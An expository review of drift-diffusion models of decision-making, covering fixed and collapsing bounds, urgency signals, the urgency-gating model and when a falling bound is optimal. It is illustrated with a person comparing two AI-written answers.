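# Collapsing decision bounds and urgency signals in long deliberation

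## Fixed bounds, falling bounds and urgency signals

Many decisions rest on noisy evidence that arrives gradually, so a person must decide when to stop deliberating as well as which option to choose. Mathematical psychologists model stopping with a bound, the amount of net evidence for one option over the other at which the person commits to a choice. In the standard model, the bound stays at the same height throughout a decision. In some rival models, it falls over time and is called a collapsing bound. Others add an urgency signal, which grows with elapsed time regardless of the evidence and pushes the person towards a response.

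Suppose a person is comparing two long answers an AI system gave to the same question. She has been reading for six minutes. One answer has the clearer explanation, the other covers an exception the first omits, and each contains a claim she is unsure about. She is no surer than she was three minutes ago, but she is about to pick one. Either she has finally gathered as much evidence as she would have wanted at the start, or she now wants less. Developers train AI systems on large collections of such comparisons, and testers use them to decide which system is better. If people's bounds fall during a long read, the slowest verdicts rest on the least net evidence, and they may still get the same weight in the data as the others.

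### The diffusion model

The models grew out of research on much shorter decisions, most of which take about a second. A popular laboratory example is the random-dot task, in which some dots on a screen drift together to the left or right while the rest jump at random, and the viewer reports the direction of the drift. The share of dots that move together is called the coherence. As Standage, Blohm and Dorris (2014) point out in *On the neural implementation of the speed-accuracy trade-off*, experimenters can control it precisely, so they can choose how hard each trial is. At low coherence, a single glimpse gives almost no information about the direction. A viewer who adds up many glimpses does better, because the random jumps tend to cancel out, leaving the common drift.

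The diffusion model puts this adding-up into one line:

dX = v dt + s dW

Here X is the running total of net evidence, which starts at zero, and dX is its change over a very short time dt. The drift rate v is the average speed at which evidence builds towards the correct option. The last term is noise, where dW is a random change that is equally likely to be positive or negative, and s sets the size of the noise. The person stops when X reaches either bound, responding correctly at +a and making an error at -a.

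Without any bounds, the total after t seconds would average vt, with a standard deviation of s times the square root of t. Waiting improves accuracy because the signal grows in proportion to time and the noise grows more slowly. With v = 1 and s = 1, the total after one second averages 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and it is on the wrong side of zero in about 16% of cases. After four seconds it averages 4 with a standard deviation of 2, and it is on the wrong side in only about 2% of cases.

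In the random-dot task, researchers commonly tie the drift rate, v, to coherence. *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations*, for example, describes a fit in which the drift rate is proportional to coherence, apart from a small constant bias. A choice between two AI answers has no equivalent variable to set, but the drift rate would be high where one answer is plainly wrong and near zero where the two are about equally good.

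The noise level s has no natural unit. *Testing the Drift-Diffusion Model* (Fudenberg, Newey and colleagues, 2019) shows that dividing drift rate, bound and noise by the same number doesn't change the predicted choices or decision times. So modellers fix s by convention, some at 1 and others at 0.1. Some authors put the bounds at 0 and a, which makes their a twice the one used here.

Two formulas carry most of what follows. When the total starts midway between the bounds, the share of correct responses is

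accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(-2va/s²))

and the average time to reach a bound is

mean decision time = (a/v) tanh(va/s²)

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, a curve that rises from 0 and levels off at 1. Srivastava, Holmes and Simen (2016) give both in compact form in *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes*, with a for the drift rate and z for the bound. The time formula is less mysterious than it looks. At the moment of stopping, the total stands at +a after a correct response and at -a after an error, so with a proportion p correct it averages a(2p - 1). Evidence builds at v per second on average. The mean time is therefore a(2p - 1)/v, and tanh(va/s²) is just 2p - 1 written out.

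With s = 1, v = 1 and a = 1, the person is correct 88% of the time and takes 0.76 seconds on average. These settings are realistic, since Srivastava and colleagues put va/s² at around 1 for typical two-choice data. If she raises her bound to 1.5, she is correct 95% of the time and takes 1.36 seconds. Raising it again to 2 brings accuracy to 98% and adds almost another 0.6 seconds, so the second increase adds about as much time as the first but improves accuracy less.

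The trade-off between speed and accuracy is worse on hard items. With v = 0.25, a bound of 1 gives 62% correct in 0.98 seconds, and a bound of 1.5 gives 68% in 2.15 seconds. When the drift rate is zero, accuracy is 50% at any bound, so raising the bound only increases the mean time, which is a²/s², or 2.25 seconds for a bound of 1.5.

Recorded response times are longer than these figures because they include non-decision time, which a person spends perceiving the display and making the response. If that takes 0.3 seconds, the 0.76 seconds above would be recorded as 1.06 seconds. Modellers usually estimate non-decision time along with the model's other parameters, because they can measure only the total response time.

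Most applications also need drift variability, meaning differences in drift rate from one decision to the next, even among items of the same nominal difficulty. It is easy to confuse with the noise term, which changes the total from moment to moment within a decision, whereas drift variability makes one whole decision easier or harder than the next. A viewer may attend better on some trials, or one cloud of dots with 10% coherence may happen to give a clearer impression than another with the same coherence. The modeller usually draws a fresh drift rate for each trial from a normal distribution and estimates the distribution's spread, as Evans (2019) describes in *A method, framework, and tutorial for efficiently simulating models of decision-making*. That spread is hard to estimate well. In *Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling*, Huang, Schumacher and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network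 to estimate the parameters of a very large family of decision models, and they single out drift variability as a parameter that the data can identify only to a limited extent.

Researchers assumed a constant bound partly because it has a basis in statistics. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Time-varying boundaries for diffusion models of decision making and response time*, trace it to the sequential probability ratio test, which samples observations until the odds favor one of two hypotheses strongly enough. Choosing a constant bound in that test amounts to choosing an error rate. The assumption also worked in practice. Boehm, Hawkins and colleagues (2015), in *Of monkeys and men*, write that the diffusion model accounted for data from a vast range of perceptual tasks over almost 40 years, nearly always with a bound that the person sets before the trial and keeps constant throughout.

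### Letting the bound fall

A collapsing-bound model replaces the constant a of the standard model with a function of time, b(t), so the bounds are +b(t) and -b(t). This changes only the stopping rule, and evidence accumulates as before.

Models use different shapes for the falling bound. A linear bound, b(t) = a - ct, falls by the same amount every second. An exponential bound, b(t) = a exp(-ct), falls by the same proportion every second. A hyperbolic bound, b(t) = a/(1 + ct), falls quickly at first and then ever more slowly. In each case, a is the starting height and c sets the speed of the fall. The table shows one bound of each kind. All start at 1.5, and c is set so that the three falling bounds reach 1 after one second.

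| Form | b(t) | Start | 1 s | 2 s | 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Linear | 1.5 - 0.5t | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | none left (zero at 3 s) |
| Exponential | 1.5 exp(-0.405t) | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Hyperbolic | 1.5/(1 + 0.5t) | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The three falling bounds nearly coincide during the first second and diverge later, when most decisions are already over. With v = 1, about four in five decisions end within two seconds even under the fixed bound, and more do under any of the falling ones. An experiment therefore yields the fewest responses in the part of the curve where the forms differ, which leaves a researcher little data for determining the exact shape of someone's bound. The forms also differ in principle, because the linear bound reaches zero, at which point the person must respond whatever the evidence, while the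 exponential and hyperbolic bounds only approach it.

A bound can also level off above zero. *Distributed Coding of Evidence Accumulation across the Mouse Brain* includes an exponential bound that does this, alongside a linear one. In the random-dot fit with coherence-dependent drift mentioned earlier, the bound stays level until a certain moment and then drops with the square of the time since that moment.

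Rather than commit to one of these, some authors use a Weibull function, which can imitate several of them. One way to write it is

b(t) = m + (a - m) exp(-(t/τ)^k)

where m is the floor, τ sets when most of the fall takes place and k sets how abrupt it is. With k = 1 this is an exponential fall to a floor. With a large k the bound stays almost flat until about time τ and then drops steeply, much as it might for someone who has a deadline in view. With a very large τ it hardly moves at all within a normal decision, so the fixed bound is in there too. A modeller who does not know in advance how people lower their bounds, or whether they do, can let the data choose.

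A function that can take many shapes can also fit chance patterns in the data. Evans reports no consensus on the function's form except that it should decrease, and he advises researchers to choose a theoretically motivated function before the analysis. That seems right, but it is hard to do while different theories imply different curves.

A decision bound can fall without the decision-maker growing impatient. An accumulator model, or race model, keeps a separate total for each option and stops when either total reaches its own bound. Suppose each piece of evidence adds one point to one of two totals, and five points win. A 5-0 result comes after five pieces of evidence, with a lead of five. A 5-2 result comes after seven, with a lead of three, and a 5-4 result comes after nine, with a lead of one. Measured by the lead, or net evidence, the bound drops by one point with each additional piece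 of evidence, although the five-point target stays fixed. Zhang and colleagues credit this equivalence to earlier work by Pike and use a numerical method to look for the corresponding bounds when evidence varies continuously. Whether a bound is fixed or falling therefore depends on which quantity the model adds up, and a claim that someone's bound collapses is always a claim about net evidence.

### Urgency signals

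Other authors leave the bound where it is and let time act on the evidence instead. At each moment the model multiplies the accumulated total X(t) by an urgency signal u(t), which starts at 1 and grows, and compares the product with a fixed bound a. The person chooses the upper option as soon as

u(t) X(t) ≥ a

Divide both sides by u(t), which is always positive, and the same condition reads

X(t) ≥ a/u(t)

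The lower bound works the same way with the signs reversed. A growing multiplier u(t) on the accumulated evidence therefore predicts the same choice and response time for every decision as a bound that falls as a/u(t), so no behavioural experiment could tell them apart. If urgency grows linearly, u(t) = 1 + ct, the equivalent bound is a/(1 + ct), the hyperbolic form. An urgency signal that grows exponentially gives the exponential bound. *Spatiotemporal dynamics of random stimuli account for trial-to-trial variability* also treats an urgency signal as theoretically equivalent to a collapsing bound, and describes the overall shape of both as still unclear.

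The equivalence depends on where the multiplication happens. If urgency multiplies each new piece of evidence before it joins the total, later evidence permanently counts for more. With u(t) = 1 + 0.5t, a glimpse at four seconds counts three times as much as one at the start. If urgency multiplies the running total instead, early and late glimpses always have the same weight as each other. Published descriptions do not always distinguish these two models. Boehm and colleagues, for example, write in one place of multiplying the incoming evidence and in another of multiplying the accumulated evidence. They add that urgency makes the final decision more variable because it magnifies momentary fluctuations. This makes better sense for a multiplier on incoming evidence, since the algebra above shows that a multiplier on the running total adds no variability beyond what the matching falling bound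 produces.

Leak makes earlier evidence fade from the total, and in the urgency-gating model it fades very quickly. A falling bound can still replace the urgency signal, but the total that reaches the bound then reflects mostly recent evidence.

Urgency can also be additive, meaning that a signal u(t) is added to the evidence. The signal has to help both options equally, because adding a growing quantity to a single net total would always push it towards the upper bound, biasing the decision towards one option. In a race model, each option has its own total, and both totals receive the same boost. An option wins when its total plus u(t) reaches the bound a, which is the same as its total reaching a - u(t). A linear additive signal therefore acts like a linear fall in the bound. With a = 1.5 and u(t) = 0.5t, for example, the evidence that an option needs falls to zero at three seconds.

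Multiplicative and additive urgency signals differ most clearly when the evidence is perfectly balanced. Zero multiplied by any urgency is still zero, so with a multiplicative signal the person needs some fluctuation in the evidence, however slight, to reach a decision. An additive signal eventually forces a response even if the evidence favors neither option. In practice, noise keeps the evidence from staying perfectly balanced for long, and Boehm and colleagues judge the predictions of additive urgency to be very similar to those of collapsing bounds.

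Neither a falling bound nor an urgency signal measures how hurried a person feels. Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Knowing When to Move*, a review of 28 publications that apply such models to drivers and pedestrians. They note that time pressure comes from the task or the surroundings, and that a falling bound is one way to represent the urgency it may produce. Someone could calmly lower her bound because she has learned that if she is still undecided between two answers after five minutes, she tends to stay undecided.

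### What happens to slow decisions

Fixed and falling bounds differ most clearly in conditional accuracy, the share of correct responses among decisions that took a given length of time. This difference follows from how reliably a given total of accumulated evidence indicates the correct response.

Suppose the running total is x after t seconds. If the drift rate is +v, x points to the correct option, and if it is -v, x points to the wrong one. Without bounds, the possible totals at time t form a bell curve around vt in the first case and a bell curve of the same width around -vt in the second. The ratio of the first curve's height to the second's at x is exp(2vx/s²), which does not depend on t. A total of 1 is therefore equally strong evidence after half a second and after ten seconds, provided that the size of the drift rate is known and is the same on every trial.

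The ratio also holds for each separate path that the total might have taken to x, and this is why it survives the introduction of bounds, moving or not. A decision that ends at time t ends with the total at b(t). Its chance of being correct is therefore

conditional accuracy at time t = 1 / (1 + exp(-2v b(t)/s²))

Fudenberg and colleagues use the same relation, with s set to 1, as the basis of a statistical test of the diffusion model.

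Under a fixed bound, b(t) equals a, and the formula returns the ordinary accuracy for every t, so slow decisions are as accurate as fast ones. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) states the equivalent result that, for a fixed drift rate and bound, the time to reach a decision is independent of which option wins. Errors and correct responses therefore have the same distribution of decision times. A person in the model who takes a long time is still waiting for the usual amount of evidence, and she has it when she stops. Many people find this surprising, since it seems natural that a long struggle should end in a worse answer.

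With the hyperbolic bound from the table, b(t) = 1.5/(1 + 0.5t), and v = 1 and s = 1, the quickest decisions end near a height of 1.5 and are 95% correct. By one second the bound has fallen to 1, and decisions that end there are 88% correct. Accuracy is 82% at two seconds and 73% at four. Errors therefore rise from one decision in twenty to more than one in four, even though the evidence arrives at the same rate and with the same noise throughout. A person with this bound is as accurate as the slower of the two fixed-bound deciders above when she decides very quickly, as accurate as the faster one when she takes a second, and less accurate than either when she takes longer.

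The bound's shape matters more here than in the first second. At two seconds, accuracy is 79% with the exponential bound in the table and 73% with the linear one. By three seconds, the linear bound has reached zero and accuracy is 50%.

The drop in accuracy also depends on how hard the item is. For a hard item (v = 0.25), conditional accuracy under the hyperbolic bound falls from 68% at the start to 56% at four seconds. For an easy one (v = 2), it falls from nearly 100% to 88%, though few easy decisions last that long. Items of medium difficulty lose the most accuracy, because hard items start only a little above chance and easy items stay fairly accurate even with a low bound.

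A falling bound also changes the distribution of response times. Under a fixed bound the distribution has a long tail, because most decisions end early but a few take much longer to reach a bound. A falling bound shortens the tail by ending these slow decisions sooner. The effect is strongest when the evidence is weak, as Boehm and colleagues also note. For example, when the dots have no common motion (v = 0), about 14% of decisions are still open after four seconds with the bound fixed at 1.5, compared with below 1% with the hyperbolic bound. Non-decision time shifts both distributions to the right but doesn't change this difference.

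A falling bound would therefore produce data with a short tail and with slow responses that are less accurate than fast ones. Accuracy can also be used to calculate the bound itself. Rearranging the formula, again with s = 1, shows that b(t) equals the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct response at time t, divided by 2v. Conditional accuracies of 95%, 88%, 82% and 73% correspond to log odds of about 3, 2, 1.5 and 1. Since v = 1, halving these recovers the heights 1.5, 1, 0.75 and 0.5. Fudenberg and colleagues call the bound calculated this way the revealed boundary. They recover the drift rate from the same data, using how lopsided and how quick the choices are, and then check whether the drift rate and bound together reproduce the observed distribution of decision times. If they do not, no diffusion model fits the data.

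The method requires decision times, so an error in the estimate of non-decision time assigns each accuracy to the wrong time on the curve. This error is harmless if the bound is flat, but not if it falls. The method also requires a single drift rate. If the items differ in difficulty, or if drift variability makes some trials harder than others, slow responses will come disproportionately from the harder trials, and accuracy will decline with time even if the bound is constant.

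## When lowering the bound is the best policy

The link between slow decisions and hard items, which can mislead a researcher, is useful to the person deciding. If she is still undecided after a long time, the item is probably hard, and she may do better to settle for less evidence and move on. That depends on how the items vary in difficulty, whether she might run out of time and what else she could be doing.

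### Why a single known difficulty calls for a fixed bound

Suppose a person knows how fast evidence builds but not which option it favors, and she loses the same amount for every second she deliberates. A given total of evidence then gives her the same confidence whenever she reaches it, and new evidence will keep arriving at the same average speed with the same noise. Her prospects therefore depend only on her current total. If continuing is worthwhile with a total of 0.5 after one second, it is also worthwhile with 0.5 after a minute, since stopping won't give her the minute back. *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki, 2015) explains that if her total is near zero after a long wait, she dismisses what she has seen as noise and in effect starts again, because she knows that the options differ by a fixed amount.

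Wald and Wolfowitz proved that the statistical test behind the fixed bound reaches a required accuracy with the smallest average number of observations. *Time-varying decision boundaries* (Malhotra, Leslie and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the rule with a financial adviser who watches an asset's value move up and down before recommending whether to buy or sell it. If all assets are equally hard to judge and she starts out requiring one direction to lead by three movements, she should still require a lead of three after ten movements or a hundred.

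The best height for the bound depends on the difficulty. Suppose a correct response is worth 1, an error is worth nothing and each second costs 0.1. With s = 1, the accuracy and time formulas given earlier yield these best bounds:

| Drift rate | Best bound | Correct | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0 s |
| 0.25 | 0.62 | 58% | 0.38 s |
| 1 | 1.34 | 94% | 1.17 s |
| 4 | 0.72 | 99.7% | 0.18 s |

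The best bound is highest for items of medium difficulty. On very easy items, a small amount of accumulated evidence is already convincing, and on very hard ones, more evidence improves accuracy too little to justify the time. When the drift rate is zero, the person should guess immediately.

### When some items may be toss-ups

Now suppose that half the items have a drift rate of +1 or -1, with equal probability. The other half are toss-ups with a drift rate of 0, on which either response has a 50% chance of being correct. The person can't tell in advance which kind of item she has been given. As before, s = 1.

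By the ratio given earlier, a total of x is exp(2x) times as likely under a drift rate of +1 as under -1, whatever the time. But after t seconds, it is exp(x - t/2) times as likely under +1 as under 0. For a given x, this second ratio shrinks as time passes, because a nonzero drift should move the total further and further from zero.

If the total is 1 after half a second, and the three possibilities are weighted by how common they are, there is a 48% chance that the drift rate is +1, a 7% chance that it is -1 and a 45% chance that the item is a toss-up. The upper option is correct in the first case and in half of the toss-ups, so she would be 71% confident in choosing it. With the same total after four seconds, the chance of +1 is only 15% and the chance of a toss-up is 83%, so her confidence would be 57%.

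| Time | Chance of a toss-up | Confidence with a total of 1 | Confidence if she then learned the true drift rate | Total needed for 71% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 45% | 71% | 77% | 1.0 |
| 2 s | 64% | 64% | 68% | 1.5 |
| 4 s | 83% | 57% | 59% | 2.4 |

As the last column shows, she would have to raise her bound over time to stay 71% confident, from 1 at half a second to 2.4 at four seconds. Lowering the bound therefore means accepting less confidence, which makes sense because more evidence on a probable toss-up isn't worth the time it takes. After four seconds with a total of 1, even learning the true drift rate would raise her average chance of being correct by only about two percentage points. If a second is worth a tenth of a correct response, that gain would justify about 0.2 seconds of waiting. Real evidence would justify less because it is noisy.

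Drugowitsch and colleagues (2012) made a general case for falling bounds in *The cost of accumulating evidence in perceptual decision making*. As Malhotra and colleagues describe it, the 2012 model draws the difficulty of each decision at random from a symmetric distribution, such as the normal, and subtracts from the reward for every observation. Under these conditions, the policy that yields the most reward per unit of time lowers the bound during each decision.

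Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki reach a similar conclusion for choices in which the loss from a mistake grows with the difference in value between the options. Their decider doesn't know the value of either option, and her initial beliefs about each follow a normal distribution. While she deliberates, she receives a noisy signal of each value, and each second reduces her payoff by the same amount. She learns how far apart the options are as well as which is better. If the accumulated difference between the signals is still near zero after a long time, the options are probably almost equally good, so she loses little by choosing the worse one. She also learns less from each further second than from the one before.

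They prove that the best bound on net evidence tends to zero at the rate 1/t, which means that late in a decision, doubling the time spent roughly halves the bound. No exact formula for it is known, but for long decisions it comes very close to

b(t) = 1 / (2cα²(1/σ² + t/α²))

where c is the cost per second, α is the noisiness of each option's signal and σ is the standard deviation of the decider's initial beliefs. This is the hyperbolic form introduced earlier, so at least one of the shapes that modellers fit to data has a basis in theory. With c = 0.05 and both α and σ equal to 1, it gives a bound of about 1 after nine seconds and 0.5 after nineteen.

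In the model, slow choices are worse on average if the person's initial beliefs are right. This need not hold across different kinds of choice. Someone may take longer to choose between two apartments than between two lunches, even when the difference in value is the same, because she starts out less certain about what an apartment is worth to her.

### Mixtures that make the best bound fall, stay level or rise

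The best bound does not always fall when items vary in difficulty. Malhotra and colleagues calculated the best policy for various mixtures of difficulty with dynamic programming, which finds the best action in each state by comparing the values of stopping and continuing. In their task, each observation moves the total up or down by one. An item's difficulty is the probability that an observation points in the correct direction, and a delay as long as 150 observations follows each response. Observations carry no penalty of their own, so the only drawback of taking longer is that the decider gets to fewer items.

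If every observation has a 70% chance of pointing the right way, the best bound is a lead of five. If half the items are toss-ups instead, the best bound starts at four and falls to zero by the 44th observation. Malhotra and colleagues also prove that the bound must eventually reach zero whenever a mixture contains toss-ups. But this fall depends on the hard items being nearly uninformative. When observations on the hard items are right 52% or 55% of the time, the bound falls a little and then barely changes. At 60%, it stays at five for at least the first 50 observations, as it would if every item were easy.

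The best bound can also rise over time. If observations are right 95% of the time on half the items and 60% on the other half, the best bound starts at a lead of four and rises to six. The decider can start with a low bound because a small lead is nearly conclusive on the easy items. If she hasn't reached it quickly, the item is probably hard, and since hard items in this mixture are still worth working on, she should then require a larger lead.

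In general, the best bound starts at a compromise between the best bounds for the easy items alone and the hard items alone. If it moves, it moves towards the bound for the hard items. It can rise or fall because, as the table above shows, the best bound is higher for a drift rate of 1 than for a drift rate of either 0 or 4.

Even where the best bound on net evidence rises over time, the decider's confidence on reaching it falls, because the item is increasingly likely to be hard. A researcher who defines the bound as a level of confidence could therefore describe it as falling even though the required net evidence rises.

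There is some early evidence that people do raise their bounds. The conference poster *Do time-dependent decision boundaries exist?* (Heinke, Ludwig and Deakin, 2025) reports a random-dot experiment with four levels of noise. Participants' estimated bounds were higher for noisier displays, even when the levels came in random order and participants couldn't know which was next. The researchers infer that the bounds rose during the decision, but they have not yet fitted a model with a rising bound.

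Malhotra and colleagues consider two further changes to the task. One is an option to pass, which the decider should never use when all items are equally hard, because the next one would take just as much work. When some items are toss-ups, passing can be best after a long wait with little evidence either way, but only if the delay it causes is short enough. The best policy includes passing when the delay is 20 observations, but when it is 40, it is better to guess before waiting that long.

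The other change is to make one option more likely from the start. If the upper option is correct on 70% of items and all items are equally hard, the decider should require a lead of four for that option and six for the other throughout. When some items may be toss-ups, her initial expectation should count for more as time passes, because a long wait suggests that the evidence is unreliable. Eventually, her best choice may be the option she expected, even if the evidence leans slightly against it.

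### Deadlines

A fixed deadline can make the best bound fall over time even when the decider knows exactly how hard the item is. At the last opportunity, she should answer whatever her total evidence. One step earlier, she should wait only if one more observation could help enough to justify the delay, which happens only when she is close to undecided. Working backwards from the deadline gives a bound that starts high and falls to zero.

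People often don't know exactly when time will run out, or they misjudge how much has passed. Frazier and Yu, in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, prove that the best bound never rises in such cases if two conditions hold. First, the penalty for missing the deadline must be at least half the penalty for an error. Otherwise someone who is nearly undecided might prefer to let time run out, since a guess has a 50% chance of being wrong. Second, the risk that the deadline is about to arrive must not fall over time. An interruption that will come either within a minute or not for an hour breaks this condition, because the risk drops after the first minute. If the risk is the same at every moment, the bound should stay level, because the person's situation never changes.

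Frazier and Yu also simulated deadlines that arrived after 40 observations on average. The more the deadline varied, the lower the best bound was and the earlier it fell, because the risk of missing the deadline began earlier in the decision. They predict that people with a poor sense of time should respond earlier and less accurately. A larger constant penalty per unit of time also lowered the bound.

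Deadlines and mixed difficulty lead to bounds with different shapes. Bornstein and Shvartsman, in *Distinguishing between descriptive and rational approaches to collapsing decision bounds*, note that Frazier and Yu's bounds for deadlines stay high and then drop steeply, whereas Drugowitsch and colleagues' bounds for mixed difficulty fall quickly and then level off. A researcher who fits only one of these shapes could miss a bound that falls for the other reason.

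### The cost of time and the opportunities it displaces

Waiting carries a penalty even without a deadline. *Optimal policy for value-based decision-making* gives the example of someone who studies a lunch menu for so long that she misses the waiter again or is late for a meeting. If the difficulty is known and every second carries the same penalty, a larger penalty lowers the best bound, but the bound stays constant over time. It falls during the decision only if later seconds carry a larger penalty than earlier ones, for example because concentrating takes more effort as time passes.

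Opportunity cost, the value of whatever else the person could have done, is a particularly important cost of time. Someone who works through a series of decisions may want to maximize her reward rate, which Barendregt, Gold and colleagues (2022), in *Normative decision rules in changing environments*, write as

reward rate = (average reward - average cost of gathering evidence) / (average trial length + average interval between trials)

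If a participant normally earns 0.1 correct responses per second, each extra second on the current item means 0.1 fewer correct responses elsewhere. She should decide faster when the reward rate is higher, but if the rate is constant, she gives up the same amount with every second. A constant rate therefore gives her no reason to lower the bound during a decision of known difficulty.

Puelma Touzel, Cisek and Lajoie (2022), in *Performance-gated deliberation*, nevertheless propose opportunity cost as the source of urgency. In their rule, the person tracks two costs. The deliberation cost is her reward rate multiplied by the time she has spent on the item. The commitment cost is the difference between the most she could earn and what she expects to earn by answering now. She commits when the growing deliberation cost reaches the shrinking commitment cost. If a correct response is worth 1 and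 her reward rate is 0.1 per second, she needs to be 90% confident after one second, 80% after two and 60% after four. After five seconds she answers whatever her confidence.

This rule produces a falling bound even when the difficulty is known and a fixed bound would be best. With a drift rate of 1 or -1, the net evidence required drops from 1.1 after one second to 0.7 after two and 0.2 after four. The rule compares total costs, so time already spent counts as a reason to stop. A decider who maximizes her reward rate ignores that time and continues only if she expects further deliberation to gain her more than it costs.

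Puelma Touzel and colleagues call the rule a heuristic and argue that it is useful when circumstances change. An optimal decider has to learn the value of waiting in every situation, and much of that knowledge can become useless when the environment changes. Their rule needs only a current estimate of how well things are going, which a person can get by averaging recent rewards. In a simulation, agents fed at berry patches until the researchers scrambled the patches' identities. A conventional learning method could then lose everything it had gained, while the heuristic performed as before. The test favored the heuristic, because the researchers had designed the task so that their rule was the optimal solution.

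The rule also makes urgency depend on circumstances outside the current decision. The better a person has been doing lately, the more she loses with each second she deliberates, and the faster her urgency grows. A queue of waiting items could have a similar effect if it made her time seem more valuable.

### When the evidence changes during the decision

In the cases so far, the quality of the evidence stayed the same throughout a decision. Barendregt and colleagues worked out the best policy for when it changes at a known moment. If the evidence is about to become much clearer, a decider has more reason to wait than she will after the change, so she should be reluctant to settle before it. If the evidence is about to become worse, she has less reason to wait and can accept a weaker case. The best bound may therefore move up or down during a single decision, and it can move before the evidence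 changes. They kept the penalty per unit of time constant so that any movement in the bound would come from the task. A single change in evidence quality always shifted the bound in one direction.

Changes in reward had more varied effects. When the reward for a correct response started very low and was due to rise, the best policy was to wait for the rise however strong the evidence. When it started very high and was due to fall, the bound dropped to zero just before the change, so the decider always responded while the reward was still high. For less extreme changes, the best bound could move one way and then back. These policies require the decider to know in advance how the reward will change. If she has to work out the current reward from noisy clues, the bound follows her estimate of it. The researchers then tested the theory on human response times.

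### How much the best bound gains

A falling bound often earns only slightly more than a well-chosen fixed bound. In the earlier mixture, half the items are toss-ups and the rest have a drift rate of 1 or -1. With a time penalty of 0.1 per second, guessing immediately earns 0.50 per item on average, while the best fixed bound, about 0.81, earns 0.61 after the penalty. Someone who could identify the toss-ups at once would guess on those, use a bound of 1.34 on the rest and earn 0.66. No falling bound can do better than that, because it has to work without this information. It therefore adds at most 0.05 to what the best fixed bound earns, even with this many toss-ups, the items that most favor a falling bound.

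Barendregt and colleagues compared their best policy with a fixed bound and a version of the urgency-gating model. The best policy had the largest advantage when the reward rose during a decision. When the reward fell, all three earned similar amounts. This is a problem for the case for falling bounds, because one would expect urgency to help when the reward is about to drop.

Malhotra and colleagues also estimated the best bounds for the mixtures of difficulty in a set of published experiments. These bounds were nearly level, and where they fell, the slope would have been very hard to detect from response times. The estimates are rough, because nobody knows exactly how much evidence a participant gets from a given percentage of moving dots. But if they are about right, it was reasonable for participants in those experiments to keep their bounds fixed.

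A small advantage is also hard to learn from experience. With a drift rate of 1 on every item, someone who sets a fixed bound at 1 or 1.7 instead of the best value, 1.34, loses less than 2% of her net earnings. She would need a lot of practice to notice. *Overcoming Indecision by Changing the Decision Boundary*, an experimental study of bounds that change over time, reports that participants earned close to the maximum reward rate but did not follow the optimal policy.

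People may also want something other than the highest reward rate. Malhotra and colleagues cite several studies in which participants set their bounds too high for that goal, as if they valued accuracy for its own sake, and the excess grew as the task became harder. Such a person might keep working on a probable toss-up long after moving on would give her a higher reward rate. Boehm and colleagues point out that most studies that explain falling bounds by reward rate never manipulated the rewards. In the human experiment by Drugowitsch and colleagues, participants' pay did not depend on their performance. *Incorporation of a Cost of Deliberation Time in Perceptual Decision Making* (Kira, Zylberberg and Shadlen, 2025) tests the explanation more directly by varying the cost of time.

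A close match between someone's bound and an optimal one would be weak evidence that she is optimizing. Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki prove that for any finite bound, whether it rises, falls or stays level, some cost of time makes it the best policy. A researcher who can choose that cost after seeing the data can therefore make almost any behaviour look rational. The theory can be tested only if the costs are fixed in advance.

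## The urgency-gating model and tests with changing evidence

Most of the policies in the previous section assume that a person keeps adding up evidence and only has to decide when to stop. Cisek, Puskas and El-Murr (2009), in *Decisions in Changing Conditions*, questioned whether people add up evidence this way. In their urgency-gating model, a person responds to how the evidence looks now, or looked a fraction of a second ago, and urgency that grows over time makes her accept weaker evidence.

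### How the model works

The person first takes in the momentary evidence E, which is positive when the display favors the first option, negative when it favors the second and zero when it is balanced. In Barendregt and colleagues' formulation of the original version, E is the current probability that the first option is correct, minus one half.

A low-pass filter, which averages out fast changes and passes on slow ones, then smooths this signal. Leaving noise aside, its output F follows

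τ dF = (E - F) dt

so F always moves towards the current evidence. The time constant τ sets how quickly it moves. If τ is 0.2 seconds, F covers 63% of the distance to a new level within 0.2 seconds and 95% within 0.6. Old evidence fades at the same pace. After half a second it has 8% of its original weight, and after a full second it has less than 1%. Researchers who fix the time constant in advance usually set it somewhere between 100 and 250 milliseconds.

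The model next multiplies F by an urgency signal that grows in proportion to elapsed time, ct, and compares the product with a fixed bound a. The person chooses the first option as soon as

ct F(t) ≥ a

and the other option as soon as the product reaches -a.

Like any growing multiplier, this urgency signal is equivalent to a falling bound, here a/(ct), so the leak is what distinguishes the model from one with a collapsing bound. A collapsing-bound model compares the bound with the total of all the evidence so far, whereas this model compares it with a smoothed snapshot of the last few hundred milliseconds. Standage and colleagues likewise identify the time constant as the main difference between urgency gating and a leaky accumulator with a decreasing bound. If τ were much longer than the decision, F would behave like a running total, and the model would become a diffusion model with a hyperbolic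 bound.

Leak and urgency can therefore vary independently. Cisek (2023), in *The neural mechanisms of dynamic decisions*, draws the possibilities as a map, which reduces to four corners:

| | No growth in urgency | Growing urgency |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no leak | Diffusion model with a fixed bound | Diffusion model with a falling bound |
| Fast leak | Leaky accumulator with a fixed bound | Urgency-gating model |

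The name "urgency gating" refers to only one of the model's two ingredients. Boehm and colleagues use it for a version that accumulates evidence without leak, which belongs in the top right corner of the table.

Cisek gives two reasons why it could be sensible for people to discard most of their evidence. First, the world changes, and a person who has built up a large total for one option needs a long time to reverse it. Second, successive looks at the same thing are partly redundant. The optimal statistical test adds up independent observations, so a look that a person could have predicted from earlier ones should add nothing. If she counted only what was new, her total would rise quickly and then level off, like the output of a low-pass filter. It might then never reach a fixed bound without urgency. Thura and colleagues made this argument in 2012, and it is the main theoretical addition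 to the 2009 paper.

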